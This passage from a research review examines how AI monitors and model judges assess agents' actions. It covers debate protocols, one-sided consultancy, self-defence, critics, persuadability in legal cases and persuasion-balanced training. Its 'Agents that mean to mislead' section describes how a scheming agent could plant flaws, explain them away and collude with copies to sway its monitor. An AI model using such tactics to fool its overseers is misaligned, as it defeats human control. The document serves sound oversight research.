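however the errors are related to each other. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. To reverse the majority, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the supporting ones. Spreading those errors evenly gives each supporting study a 1/4 chance of being wrong and always reverses the conclusion, so ρ is 4. By contrast, an argument with 30 steps that must all be right has a ρ of 30, because a 1% chance of error in each could add up to a 30% chance of a wrong conclusion.

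The difference has large practical effects, because an honest prover's guaranteed reward is only

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

where d is the depth of the debate. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, that is 1/4,096. To tell an honest prover from a dishonest one, the estimator's own error has to be smaller still, and the upper limit on its computing cost grows with the inverse square of that error. That contributes a factor of about 17 million before the others. The limit also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, so that number has to stay small. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem, which came from an earlier definition of stability.

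If no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects true claims along with false ones. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate (2025)*, which relies on this protocol, treats that as a loss of usefulness rather than a danger. A monitor using the protocol would block honest agents when the argument that their actions are safe depends on every step being right, as it often does in careful technical work.

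Beth Barnes, replying to the post that introduced the protocol, Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), admired the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of the obfuscated arguments problem. She argued that the original difficulty was telling honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same, and that one can always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Brown-Cohen and Irving accept that it remains open whether most questions have stable arguments.

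The protocol also assumes that the estimator can draw on the prover's abilities, as it could if both were copies of one model. But a trusted monitor is often a weaker model than the agent, and an agent that knew things the estimator didn't could pick out the subclaims where the estimator was wrong. Using a copy of the agent as the estimator would remove this advantage, but the developer would then need some assurance that the two copies were not colluding.

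The evidence from training so far is discouraging but limited. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained two copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, as prover and estimator on questions about long passages of text. The training failed to produce truthful reasoning, and the models settled into uninformative behaviour or exploited weaknesses in the estimator. Guan and Hou argue that the cause is a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can teach, not just a lack of scale. Their experiment can't establish this, because a model that small may be unable to play either role well, and some of the estimator's outputs weren't valid probabilities. AISI considers all existing debate protocols insufficient in some way and lists improving them as a research problem.

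### Giving the monitor tools

A monitor that can look things up and run code can check many ordinary claims without an opponent or a formal proof. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI built an automatic code reviewer. Earlier reviewers usually saw only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code. A GPT-5 reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole project and run code. Training the model specifically for code review improved it further.

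Since both kinds of error fell, the reviewer had become better at telling real problems from apparent ones, not just stricter. OpenAI does not separate the effects of project access and running code, so it is unclear which helped more.

The reviewer's results in use are also encouraging. It commented on 36% of the code changes written entirely by OpenAI's cloud coding agent, and 46% of those comments led the author to revise the code, compared with 53% of its comments on changes written by people. However, a revision is only a rough sign that the comment was right, and the figures don't measure how many problems the reviewer missed.

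OpenAI also found that checking code can take much less computation than writing it. The reviewer found a large share of the serious problems that people had already confirmed, even with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. But as the reviewer got less computation, its performance fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. This matters for a monitor, which has to review a model's work quickly.

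The company deliberately accepted some missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms, since programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Let q be the chance that a report is right, S what a right report saves, V the cost of having a person check it, and F the harm done by a false alarm. OpenAI wanted the reviewer to report a problem only if

$$qS>V+(1-q)F$$

A monitor could use the same reasoning and reach a different conclusion. If the agent's action might destroy a shared database, the harm avoided by stopping it is so large that even an uncertain warning is worth raising.

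Running an agent's script can cause harm, so a monitor that tests it needs an isolated copy of the workspace, like the one Wu and colleagues used. The monitor should also choose some of its own tests. If it only reruns the agent's tests, it can confirm that the agent reported the results honestly, but the agent has still chosen the evidence.

### Giving the monitor the right answer

In the physics test by Yeadon and colleagues, giving monitors a reference answer from an independent source mainly helped them spot wrong conclusions. A rule that ignored the reasoning and flagged every solution with a wrong answer would have had a balanced accuracy of 0.888, well above the monitors' average with the same information. The monitors also remained poor at finding the first wrong step in faulty solutions, which they identified in 38% of cases with the reference answer, up from 26% without it.

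Monitors given false reference answers did worse than monitors given none. In 177 cases, a monitor without a reference answer had correctly identified the first error in a solution. When the researchers then labelled the solution's own wrong answer as correct, the monitors passed 55% of these solutions, compared with 1% when they had the true answer. The monitors could evidently find the errors, but often stopped reporting them when the final answer appeared to be right.

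Being more capable did not protect monitors from false references. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of the solutions with wrong answers when it had no reference, but only 19% when it had a false reference that matched the solution. The monitors also often flagged sound solutions that conflicted with a false reference, and in 83% of the new flags they blamed a particular step in the reasoning.

Reference answers are sometimes wrong by accident. Of the 99 questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense. In coding, tests often serve as the reference answer. If an agent misunderstands a request and writes both the program and its tests, the tests may pass because they contain the same misunderstanding.

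In another arrangement, monitors saw the correct answer only after giving a first verdict. They then flagged 94% of the wrong-answer solutions they had previously passed, but only 18% of the correct-answer solutions whose faulty reasoning they had missed. They identified the first wrong step in 42% of faulty solutions, the best result of any arrangement tested. But seeing that an answer was correct also led them to withdraw some justified objections to the reasoning behind it. A monitor reviewing an agent's action would make a similar mistake if it dropped a well-founded objection about permission because the agent's script passed its tests. Even if the tests show that the script deletes exactly the twelve branches the agent listed, the monitor has to read the user's messages to find out whether the agent had permission to delete them.

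## Does a one-sided defence make a model judge less accurate?

A monitor that reads an agent's justification usually sees only one side of the case. Researchers call this arrangement consultancy. One model, the consultant, argues for an answer, and a judge decides whether to accept it without seeing an opposing argument. Zhang and colleagues note that a user who reviews a single model's answer is in the same position. Consultancy experiments use questions with known answers, so researchers can count how often the judge accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones.

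### Consultants told which answer to defend

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline for testing debate. The judges were people, and they were more accurate with model consultants than with human ones, partly because models at that time argued poorly for wrong answers.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) also used models as judges, and asked them questions about science-fiction stories they could not read. The consultant could read the story and quote from it, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Each consultant argued once for the right answer and once for a wrong one. The judges chose correctly 54% of the time with a consultant, 48% with no help and 76% when they read a debate between two models.

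The researchers then made the consultants more persuasive, for example by having them write several versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This made the judges less accurate. Let a be the share of right answers that the consultant gets the judge to accept, and b the share of wrong ones. Since the consultant argues for each equally often,

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{a+(1-b)}{2}=\frac12+\frac{a-b}{2}$$

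More persuasive consultants help the judge only if their success rate rises more when they defend right answers than when they defend wrong ones, and here it rose more for wrong answers. Khan and colleagues suggest that standard training had already made the models good at defending right answers, which left more room for improvement on wrong ones. A consultant that could win every argument would leave the judge at 50% accuracy.

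An agent picks an action and then defends it, unlike a consultant whose answer researchers assign at random. A judge learns nothing from which answer such a consultant defends, but a capable model's own choice of answer is some evidence that the answer is right. The arguments may also differ, because a model that sincerely defends its own mistake may state the faulty step openly, while a model told to defend an answer it would not have given has to argue around the flaw.

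Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, regarded consultancy as a weak baseline because the consultant had a 50% chance of arguing for the wrong answer. They therefore also analysed separately the cases where the assigned answer was the one the consultant would have chosen. The consultant was right on 71% to 88% of these questions, depending on the type of task. The judges found it equally convincing whether it was right or wrong, so they scored well when it was right and badly when it was wrong. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, the judges were much better at spotting a wrong answer but slightly worse at accepting a right one. The questions the consultant got wrong were probably also harder for the judge, which may explain part of the difference.

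*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found the same dependence on the consultant for claims about Covid and the climate. Two judge models became more accurate when the consultant was right and much less accurate when it was wrong. The weaker judge, Qwen-2.5-7B, followed weak consultants as readily as strong ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also found no improvement when a single expert argued for one answer.

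### A model defending its own answer

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a monitor's situation. The judges saw the whole problem and the whole answer, and no model had to defend a position it had not chosen. The problems were 976 competitive-programming tasks, where a right answer is a program that passes hidden tests, and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new grid. In each of five pairings, a stronger model wrote and defended the answers and a weaker one judged them.

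| Task | Model that answers | Solves alone | Judge | Solves alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | 74% | Qwen3.5-35B | 65% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | 65% | Qwen3-4B | 52% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | 68% | gpt-oss-20B | 59% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | Gemini 3 Flash | 13% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | Claude Opus 4.5 | 29% |

The researchers gave the judge more text in steps. It saw the answer alone, or the answer followed by two speeches in which the model defended it. In other runs it saw the answer with an opening message from a critic, or a full exchange between the two sides. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives right and wrong answers equal weight, however common each is. If the judge accepts A right answers, rejects B wrong ones and makes E mistakes in total,

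$$\text{macro-F1}=\frac{A}{2A+E}+\frac{B}{2B+E}$$

These are the scores on the programming tasks. The second row has the same answers and speeches as the first, but a larger judge.

| Judge | Answer alone | With self-defence | With the critic's opening | Full exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.847 | 0.837 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.792 | 0.777 | 0.769 | 0.787 |

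Self-defence changed these scores by 0.03 at most, and the margins of error overlap. Yet Elasky and colleagues also report that it made judges more likely to agree with an answer whether it was right or wrong. Both findings can be true, because macro-F1 can stay the same when a judge accepts more right answers and more wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.5 is the clearest example. The published percentages for its 119 puzzles, of which Opus 4.6 had solved 72 correctly, work out to these counts:

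| What the judge saw | Right answers accepted, of 72 | Wrong answers rejected, of 47 | Verdicts correct | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 47 | 28 | 63% | 0.62 |
| With self-defence | 69 | 14 | 70% | 0.62 |
| Full exchange with critic | 71 | 25 | 81% | 0.77 |

Self-defence left Opus 4.5's macro-F1 unchanged and raised its accuracy, but halved the number of wrong answers it caught. On the measures that Cai and colleagues used, the speeches made the judge better at telling right answers from wrong ones (d′ rose from about 0.6 to 1.2) but also far more lenient (strictness fell by about 1.1).

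A monitor with the same error rates would do better on most measures if it read the defence, but it would let more harm through. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 actions are harmful. Without the defence, the monitor would stop 60 harmful actions and about 3,440 harmless ones. With it, the monitor would stop 30 and about 410. Many developers would choose to include the defence, since without it the monitor would interrupt about a third of harmless actions. But if the harm were serious, they would do better to give the monitor the information in the defence and tell it to be stricter.

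The effect varied between judges. Gemini 3 Flash shifted towards acceptance on the puzzles, as Opus 4.5 did. Qwen3-4B shifted the same way on code, where self-defence changed 126 rejections to acceptances and 70 acceptances to rejections. With Qwen3.5-35B the changes cancelled out, 58 one way and 57 the other, and with gpt-oss-20B slightly more verdicts moved towards rejection. The claim that self-defence increases agreement with both right and wrong answers therefore describes three of the five pairings well.

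A sincere explanation can both inform and mislead a judge. In one puzzle, Opus 4.6 explained its grid as four copies of the input, two of them flipped. The judge, Opus 4.5, compared some rows of the grid with that description, found that they matched, and accepted an answer with 165 wrong cells. It didn't check the puzzle example that would have shown the description was false. Judges had tested at least 89% of the wrong puzzle answers they accepted against the model's own account of the rule. When that account is correct, it saves the judge a lot of work, which is probably why judges rejected far fewer right answers after reading it.

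Cai and colleagues found that most judges of image questions became more lenient when they read explanations, but this was also hard to see in overall accuracy, which fell by less than two points on average. One judge, Gemma 3-27B, even became more accurate overall while catching fewer wrong answers. When an explanation was added to wrong answers that the judges had called definitely incorrect, they accepted 36% to 39% of those answers. They accepted only 10% when the added text was generic and looked like an explanation but didn't support the answer. This suggests that judges respond to the reasons in an explanation and not simply to its presence. However, two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they read explanations.

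### What a critic adds

In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, the critic was another instance of the model that had written the answer, and it decided for itself whether to agree with that answer. The next table shows how much the full exchange improved on self-defence. It also shows how often the judge's correct verdicts involved its own checking, such as tracing the program or deriving the puzzle's rule.

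| Judge | Gain in macro-F1, in points | Judge checked, self-defence only | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

With simpler judge instructions, Qwen3.5-35B gained 7.3 points, so the critic added roughly 7 to 16 points for the first three judges. The results for the last two could be due to chance, though the test was too small to rule out a gain of 3 to 5 points.

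Where the critic helped, it was mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. Accepted wrong answers fell from 16.0% to 8.7% of all answers for Qwen3.5-35B, from 18.3% to 8.3% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 27.7% to 18.5% for Opus 4.5. The share of right answers rejected hardly changed.

One of the programming tasks asks for a tree with n points whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The submitted program rejected only totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. When Qwen3.5-35B judged the program alone, it traced the examples in the task, found no fault and accepted it. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge worked it out again and tested a case neither side had mentioned, three points with a total of 3. The program tried to build this impossible tree, and the judge rejected the program.

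The same kind of warning failed with gpt-oss-20B. The critic correctly noted that a program went wrong when its input was zero. The judge replied with a table in which it wrongly claimed that the program had a special rule for zero, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Almost all the gain came from the critic's opening message. For the three judges that benefited, adding the later speeches left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. This could matter for a live monitor because, with Qwen3.5-35B as judge, the opening message and verdict used about half as many tokens as the full exchange and took under two minutes per problem instead of more than five.

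Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps under two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer, and the judge must check the critic's objection instead of just summarising it. In all five pairings, the answering model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that advantage isn't enough to make a critic helpful.

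Results with a larger judge support the condition about the critic's ability. Replacing Qwen3.5-35B with Qwen3.5-122B as the judge cut the gain over self-defence from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the larger judge caught more errors without help. The evidence for the condition about checking is weaker, because Claude Opus alone classified the judges' behaviour and no person had yet checked a sample of its labels. The two conditions also failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether a good critic would help a judge that doesn't check, or whether a mediocre critic would help a judge that does.

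The critic's independence seems to matter more than the amount of text. In a preliminary test on the programming tasks, the researchers replaced the consultant and critic with two consultants, each defending its own answer. Macro-F1 rose from 0.695 to 0.717 with the larger pair of models, which could be chance, and fell from 0.694 to 0.638 with the smaller pair. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), which measures how well a reader can tell from a model's justification whether the answer is right, fits with this result. Larger models and further training improved the answers without consistently making errors easier to spot, and rewording the justifications didn't reliably help. Methods that brought in other evidence, such as comparing a solution with alternative attempts or looking up facts, did help.

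Critics also make mistakes, wrongly objecting to a right answer in about 1% to 2% of puzzles and 3% to 11% of programming tasks. In one case, the critic left out a line that reduced a counter when tracing a correct program, and repeated the faulty trace after the other side pointed out the omission. If a monitor believed objections like this, it would block harmless actions.

A critic also needs a clear standard. In earlier debates on another coding benchmark, judges accepted 90% of the answers that the tests marked wrong, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. The researchers traced this to ambiguous task descriptions and faulty tests, and an automated review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. Similarly, a critic could argue well about a vague user request without establishing what the user had permitted.

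### Telling the judge to be sceptical

An easier remedy might be to tell the judge not to trust the defence. Elasky and colleagues originally instructed the judge to work through an example itself and to treat a model's defence of its own answer as biased. They also gave the answer some protection by requiring the judge to have a specific failing input before rejecting it, and to lean towards accepting it when in doubt. They then removed all of these instructions and reran the programming verdicts.

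| Judge | Answer alone | With self-defence | With the critic's opening | Full exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 → 0.746 | 0.692 → 0.774 | 0.846 → 0.847 | 0.833 → 0.847 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.801 → 0.788 | 0.805 → 0.820 | 0.847 → 0.846 | 0.837 → 0.839 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.792 → 0.723 | 0.777 → 0.753 | 0.769 → 0.707 | 0.787 → 0.732 |

Qwen3.5-35B did considerably better without the sceptical instructions when it read only one side, but removing them hardly affected the larger judge. When told to construct its own test, Qwen3.5-35B had sometimes reported a fault that did not exist. For example, it rejected a correct program for writing to the wrong end of a list, although the line just before contained a check that prevented this. Both the critic and the model that wrote the program had classed it as correct. Cai and colleagues also found that common remedies, such as warning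 judges to be careful, gave limited protection that varied between models.

With gpt-oss-20B, every score fell when the instructions were removed, partly because software could read fewer of the model's verdicts. With the full exchange, the readable share dropped from over 99% to 87%, so the instructions had apparently also helped the model format its output. A developer who changes a monitor's instructions should therefore count unreadable verdicts separately from wrong ones.

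The experiment removed four instructions at once, so it can't isolate the effect of the warning about bias. It does show that some of the critic's apparent benefit arose because the judge was worse at judging alone with them. With the larger judge and the simpler instructions, the full exchange beat self-defence by only 1.9 points, which could be chance. The critic's opening still beat the answer alone by 5.7 points.

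### Two other ways to compare

A judge that accepts every argument can still score high on accuracy. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a judge that always accepts the answer a model chooses to argue for. The model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for the right answer more than 90% of the time on a sample of school maths problems, so this judge would have been over 90% accurate without checking any of the arguments. Similarly, if 1% of actions were harmful, a monitor that approved every action would be 99% accurate.

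They propose to measure how much better an agent does by arguing for the truth. Let p₁ be the probability that the judge gives the right answer after hearing a model argue for it, and p₀ the probability it gives the wrong answer after hearing a model argue for that. The agent score difference is

$$\text{ASD}=\log p_1-\log p_0$$

Suppose a judge that hears no arguments assigns 60% probability to the right answer and 40% to the wrong one, for a score of 0.41. If an argument for the right answer raises its probability to 90%, and an argument for the wrong answer raises its probability to 80%, the score falls to 0.12. The score falls because an agent now loses much less by arguing for the wrong answer, even though the judge is more confident in the right answer when an agent argues for it.

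In their test, debate gave truth the largest advantage. A judge who read a single argument did no better than one with no help, and a judge who could also question the model, a setup called consultancy, did worse. They suggest that the conversation itself made the judge easier to manipulate. The test was small, with 100 school maths questions and one judge, GPT-4o-mini. The misleading arguments came from models that were simply told to defend a wrong answer. In this respect the test is closer to the 2024 experiments than to Elasky and colleagues' work, which may explain why consultancy looks so much worse.

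In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two models cooperate instead of debating. They used 620 expert-level questions on which the models disagreed and exactly one was right. The models looked for the point on which their disagreement rested, and either could change its answer. Averaged over two weak judges, accuracy was 62.1% with this method, 57.0% when the two models argued separately and 49.2% with debate. Judges with no help scored 19.6%.

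Two separate speakers helped the judges much more here than in Elasky and colleagues' test. The judges could barely answer the questions without help, and the researchers had selected cases in which the speakers contradicted each other.

Cooperation also left the judge little to decide. The models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607, so it almost never corrected the models when both were wrong. Trusting the better model of each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than the whole procedure. With stronger judges, debate did better than cooperation by about three points. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are sincere and acknowledge that neither method protects against a fundamentally dishonest one. Agreement between an agent and its critic is useful to a monitor only if the monitor has good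 reason to trust the critic.

### Agents that mean to mislead

The wrong answers in Elasky and colleagues' experiment were honest mistakes. The model did not know which step was wrong, so it could not steer the judge away from it. An agent that had planted the flaw would know where it was, and could choose one that was easy to explain away and save its most careful arguments for the actions that needed them. Its defence might therefore have a much larger effect than the experiment found. Code and puzzles also have answers that a judge can, in principle, work out from the problem, whereas the harm in deleting a branch may depend on whether someone gave permission.

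Choosing a critic also becomes harder. The critics that helped most were copies of the stronger model whose answers they reviewed, so if that model is untrusted, they are too. A copy of the trusted monitor would be safer. In the test with Qwen3.5-122B as both critic and judge, the critic's opening raised the judge's macro-F1 by about five points over the answer alone, which suggests a modest benefit.

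*Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) argues that training could keep even a scheming model's defence useful. It proposes letting the model choose which answer to defend and rewarding it for how convincing its argument is. If the best argument for the right answer is more convincing than the best argument for a wrong one, even a model with bad intentions gets more reward by defending the right answer. A commenter objected that nothing guarantees the right answer will be easier to defend when the judge hears only one side. A judge without expertise might accept an argument that the square root of 3 is rational as readily as an argument that it is irrational. If the wrong answer is easier to defend, the model will choose it every time, and the judge would do better if the model were assigned an answer to defend at random.

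Existing experiments do not settle the dispute. Roger, commenting on the forum post *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, noted that such experiments do not test whether a model trained to be as convincing as possible would still argue for what it believes, and that testing this probably requires fine-tuning. Kenton and colleagues point out that their models had been trained for honesty, which may have weakened the dishonest consultants.

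A better test would use a fixed set of recorded agent actions that people have labelled harmful or harmless using the user's messages and each action's effects. The monitor would judge each action alone, with a sincere justification, and with a justification from a model trained to win approval. Researchers would run each condition with and without a critic. They should use different monitors for training and for the final test, so the result doesn't depend on the quirks of one monitor. They should also report missed harmful actions and blocked harmless ones separately, since macro-F1 would have hidden the change in Opus 4.5.

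If a monitor misses 17% of harmful actions when it sees no justification, such a test would need about 1,000 harmful actions in each condition to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise to 22%. It would need fewer if the monitor judged the same actions in every condition, but probably still hundreds. Anthropic's test of auto mode had 52 real harmful actions.

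## Can a monitor learn to accept good arguments and reject bad ones?

If a developer trains a lenient monitor to resist all persuasion, it will also ignore true explanations, such as a reminder that the user approved a deletion. Hiding the agent's justifications from the monitor would then have the same effect.

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) tests models for gullibility, which is dropping a right answer after a misleading argument, and stubbornness, which is keeping a wrong answer after a valid correction. The tests used multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and safety. After answering, a model received three messages that argued for the right answer if it had been wrong, or for a plausible wrong answer if it had been right. The researchers then tried to improve Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, with a cautious instruction and with two kinds of training.

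| Version of the model | Safety: dropped a right answer | Safety: corrected a wrong answer | Knowledge: dropped a right answer | Knowledge: corrected a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94% | 72% | 97% | 99% |
| Told to be cautious | 81% | 87% | 95% | 99% |
| Trained only to resist | 1% | 1% | 7% | 14% |
| Trained to resist and to accept | 14% | 70% | 74% | 89% |

The third version would score nearly perfectly on safety questions in a test of resistance alone, although it rejected 99% of valid corrections. Subtracting the share of bad arguments a model accepts from the share of good ones it accepts gives a fairer score, because a model that accepts everything or rejects everything gets zero. On safety questions, resist-only training scores about 1 point and balanced training scores 56. Balanced training helped much less on knowledge questions, where the scores are 8 and 16.

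The 56 points probably overstate how well the model learned to weigh arguments, because balanced training also raised its accuracy on safety questions before any persuasion, from 72% to 89%. A model that has learned which answers are safe can reject an argument for an unsafe answer without examining the argument.

### Model judges in hard legal cases

Many of the cases a monitor reviews have no clearly correct answer. For example, two careful readers might disagree about whether an instruction to "clean up old branches" covers the branches on a shared server. Suttle and Lillis (2026) studied legal questions of this kind in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*. They chose 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, each with at least one dissenting judge. Four models acting as advocates wrote 1,200 short arguments, covering both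 sides of every case. Twenty model judges, some of them the same model with more or less reasoning, then read the facts and two opposing arguments by different advocates and decided who should win.

The advocates argued for either side at random, so a judge that ignored the arguments would let each advocate win about half the time. If two advocates meet n times and win m₁ and m₂ of those cases, the judge's persuadability is

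$$p=\frac{|m_1-m_2|}{2n}$$

which runs from 0, when the advocates do equally well, to 0.5, when one of them always wins. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, it ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 across the judges. For the pair that differed most, the stronger advocate won 63% of cases with the least persuadable judge and just over 90% with the most persuadable one.

A judge may score low without having formed a view of its own. If it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one, it will decide more or less at random, and no advocate will do much better than another. Suttle and Lillis therefore ran two further tests. They had each judge decide a case without arguments, then decide it again after reading only an argument for the side it had ruled against. They also swapped the order of the parties and their arguments.

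| Judge | Persuadability, both sides heard | Verdicts changed by a one-sided argument | Verdicts changed by swapping the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 0.09 | 82% | 58% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 0.11 | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger reasoning budget | 0.10 | 11% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 0.19 | 76% | 16% |

The first three judges seem about equally hard to persuade when given both sides. But GPT-5-nano changed most of its verdicts after a one-sided argument, and more than half of its decisions depended on which party came first. A developer who picked a monitor because it was hard to persuade in two-sided tests could end up with the one least able to judge.

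Swapping the order changed between 11% and 58% of each judge's verdicts, and eight of the 20 judges consistently favoured one position. A monitor that reads a justification followed by a critic's objection could have the same weakness. Running the monitor twice, once with each text first, would show which verdicts change with the order, but it would take double the compute.

The way an argument reaches the judge can matter as much as its content. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 11% of its verdicts when it read the opposing argument afresh, but 55% when the same kind of argument came as a user's reply to its earlier verdict. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. GPT-5.1 changed slightly fewer verdicts when the argument came as a reply, 11% compared with 17%. If a monitor sees the justification only after a first verdict, as has been proposed,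 a justification sent as a reply might do more damage with some models than one shown at the start. A developer should therefore probably present it as part of the record and not as a message from a user.

Suttle and Lillis also tried to separate legal content from rhetorical form. They had two copies of the same advocate argue against each other, after giving one copy a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, with win rates from 51% to 68%. Content therefore has some influence, but the effect was small, and the study can't measure how much of the rest comes from form. Two law graduates who compared pairs of arguments both rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate, as the model judges did, but neither put GPT-4o last, where the model judges consistently placed it. The graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their ratings are a weak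 standard for evaluating the model judges' preferences.

No one knows the right level of persuadability for such questions. Suttle and Lillis regard the level as ultimately a political choice, since an easily swayed judge favours whoever can afford the better advocate. Part of the problem is easier for a monitor, because it can check the record to see whether the user approved a deletion. When the request is ambiguous, the monitor can ask the user, whereas a court usually can't ask the legislators who wrote a law.

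### Length, confidence and authority

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that model judges often confuse separate qualities of a text, such as fluency and relevance, and apply their own criteria instead of the ones they were given. A monitor that confuses these qualities might mistake a well-written justification for a relevant one.

In recent measurements, judges did not uniformly prefer longer arguments. In Suttle and Lillis's cases, where no argument was supposed to exceed 300 words, arguments that made more separate points won more often with ten of the 20 judges and less often with two, both versions of Gemini 3 Pro. The number of points did not predict success with the other eight. These results may partly reflect which advocates tended to make more points. Arguments that relied mainly on the wording of the law also did better than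 those that relied on its purpose, but advocates may turn to purpose when the wording is against them.

Tan and colleagues measured the effect of appeals to authority, though on models that were answering questions themselves, not judging someone else's answer. Asserting the wrong answer without support made two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, abandon 32% of their right answers. Citing an official body raised this to 40%, as did giving a logical argument. With seven smaller open models, bare assertion worked 76% of the time, and citing an authority added nothing. These models are old, but false reference answers and false notes from a checking tool have also misled newer judges, without any persuasive language.

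Sounding confident may matter less than one would expect. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) analysed when a small model they had trained gave up its answer, and found that how confident either speaker sounded had no significant effect. Cai and colleagues similarly found that persuasive wording misled judges no more than plain explanations did.

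### Training on helpful and harmful persuasion

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues introduced a method called persuasion-balanced training, which works as follows:

1. Two small models discuss a trivia question. At each turn, the speaker writes several alternative replies, some as a persuader and some as a listener told to be open or resistant. The alternatives form a tree of possible conversations.
2. Each reply earns a point if it gives the right answer, plus all the points that later replies on its branches earn.
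3. The researchers compare replies that follow the same conversation but give different answers. The reply with the higher score becomes the preferred one.
4. They balance the examples so that resisting a wrong answer and accepting a right one are equally common.
5. The model first learns to imitate the preferred replies, and then to make them more likely than the rejected ones.

If y is a reply and its children are the possible next replies, the score is

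$$s(y)=\text{correct}(y)+\sum_{y'\in\text{children}(y)}s(y')$$

The method rewards useful doubt as well as correct answers. A reply such as "I disagree" contains no answer and earns nothing itself, but it scores 2 if it leads to two correct answers.

The researchers also trained versions of the model on only one kind of example. The next table gives the results for Llama 3.1 70B. The last column comes from a separate test in which an opponent argued for false claims.

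| Training | Kept a right answer | Adopted a right answer | Both combined | Adopted misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% | 60.8% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% | 85.8% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% | 15.1% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% | 22.7% |

Resist-only training did best on the misinformation test, which measures only resistance, but by far the worst on the balanced test, partly because some of the models trained this way had learned to refuse to answer. Only balanced training improved both the ability to accept good arguments and the ability to reject bad ones.

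However, the trained model may not have been weighing arguments. In an analysis of the 8B version, the probabilities the model gave to its own answer and to the alternative predicted with 96% accuracy whether it would switch. It switched when the other answer seemed more plausible. This approach works for trivia, where a model often recognises the right answer even if it failed to produce it.

The results of training also vary between models. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) reports that training against misleading persuasion left GPT-4o-mini 98.6% robust and raised Mistral-7B's robustness from 35.7% to 79.3%, while Llama models stayed below 14% even after training on their own failures. In these experiments, a model's confidence usually declined gradually before it changed its answer. A developer might use such a decline as a warning that a justification is gradually swaying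 the monitor.

### Consistency training

Another approach is to train a model to give the same answer with and without an irrelevant cue. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of this approach in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. In both, they started with a plain question and made a copy that added, for example, a user's preference for a wrong answer. In the first version, they trained the model to respond to the copy as it had responded to the plain question. In the second, they trained the model's internal activity on the copy to match its activity on the plain question, over the text the two share. Neither version needs a person to write the right answers.

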